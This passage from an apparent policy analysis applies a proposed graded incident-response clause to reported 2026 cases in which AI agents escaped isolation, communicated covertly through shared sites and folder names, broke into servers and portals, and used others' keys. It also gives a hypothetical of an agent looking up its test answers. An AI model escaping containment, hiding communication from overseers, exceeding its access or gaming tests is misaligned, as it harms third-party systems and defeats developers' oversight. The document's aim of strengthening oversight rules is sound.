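On 27 June staff had enough evidence for Grade 2, because they knew agents were exchanging messages and using Artifactory to get into the research network. The alarm was genuine, so the run would have stopped. Finding the route would probably have led staff to the previous day's administrator takeover, which OpenAI discovered only after the outage on 4 July.

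The restart on 7 July would have had to wait for outside testers and an outside reviewer. The testers might not have found the second route, but agents found it within a day, so testers using the same model would have had a good chance. If they had missed it, the agents' return to the internet on 8 July would have been a Grade 2 event, and their takeover of the application on Modal's platform on 9 July would have been a Grade 3 event. Both came before the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

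All of this depends on detecting the breach. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, and no alert reached its staff between the restart and 19 July. The ban on unmonitored environments in item 6 would therefore have mattered more in July than the grades.

#### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent entered a portal that belonged to someone else, so the breach is also Grade 3, despite its minor effects. The clause would have required OpenAI to inform the portal's owner within 24 hours of an alert, not months later. If OpenAI's monitors had missed the breach in June, however, the clause would not have produced an earlier warning.

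Grade 3 would not have required OpenAI to switch off every product that used the model, so it is less harsh than it may seem for an incident that did so little damage. The automatic stop applies only to agents in the same environment and any that shared something with them. The capability assessment could also conclude that the model was below every threshold, because breaking into a weakly protected portal takes little skill.

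#### A harmless sandbox error

Suppose an engineer misconfigures a sandbox, and an agent's ordinary request for a software package goes to a public website instead of an internal store. The agent installs the package and finishes its task. It has broken no rule and bypassed no control, so this does not count as an event, and the engineer corrects the setting.

If the agent notices the connection and uses it to look up the answers to its test, the event is Grade 1 and the work continues. If the agent breaks into a company's server, as Claude and Gemini models did after similar mistakes, the event is Grade 3. The engineer's error would help explain the breach but would not lower its grade.

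#### Cases near the boundary

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes two incidents from the summer that fit the grades less neatly. In one, agents found developer keys for data held by the Department of Education but gathered only public information. If they used keys issued to other people, the incident would be Grade 3 under the clause, like the Hugging Face breach. That grade is probably too severe, but a monitor cannot tell in the first minutes whether a key gives access only to public data.

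In the other incident, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. They did not enter a closed system, so the incident would be Grade 1 unless they had used someone else's account.

The German wiki incident shows the advantage of grading a breach by what the agents did instead of by the harm it caused. None of the European code's deadlines clearly covered the incident, but under the sample clause it would be at least Grade 2, because the agents were using the site to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated.

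### Fixed rules or expert judgement

The Federation of American Scientists wanted numerical thresholds so that outsiders could hold developers to their commitments. But it warned that developers might "check the boxes" on a list that soon becomes obsolete instead of judging whether a model is dangerous. It advised leaving some room for judgement in the choice of safeguards.

The argument for judgement is that nobody can list every event in advance. Before May 2026, few people would have written a rule about agents leaving each other notes in folder names. An expert can recognise that something unfamiliar is serious, or that an alarming-looking event, such as the use of a key to public data, is trivial. Stopping everything can also do harm, such as by interrupting the safety research needed to fix the problem. In September, automated systems graded earlier attempts too low and failed to stop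 the run, so people had to end it.

The argument for fixed rules is that people decide badly when they are short of time and under pressure to continue. The responders on 27 June had good evidence and still advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents also act quickly. At Hugging Face, they went from their first commands to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, so a committee that met the following day could have been too late. Outsiders can also check whether a developer obeyed a fixed rule, whereas they can rarely tell whether it used its judgement honestly.

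When OpenAI paused training for the second time, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon. It may have applied a demanding standard, but it did not specify in that statement which safeguards it needed or who had to be confident. Discretion over disclosure raises similar doubts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it.

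Fixed rules are better for deciding when to stop work, because staff have only minutes to decide and know little. An unnecessary stop usually wastes some computing time and causes delay, while continuing without justification can expose another organisation's systems. The decision to resume is better left to judgement, because there is time to investigate and let outsiders challenge the answer.

Even a fixed rule depends on judgement about where to set the grades. A developer that thinks it is stopping too often will want to move some events into a lower grade, and sometimes it will be right to do so. The clause should therefore require the developer to publish any change, with reasons, before it takes effect, and to use the old wording to grade events that have already happened.
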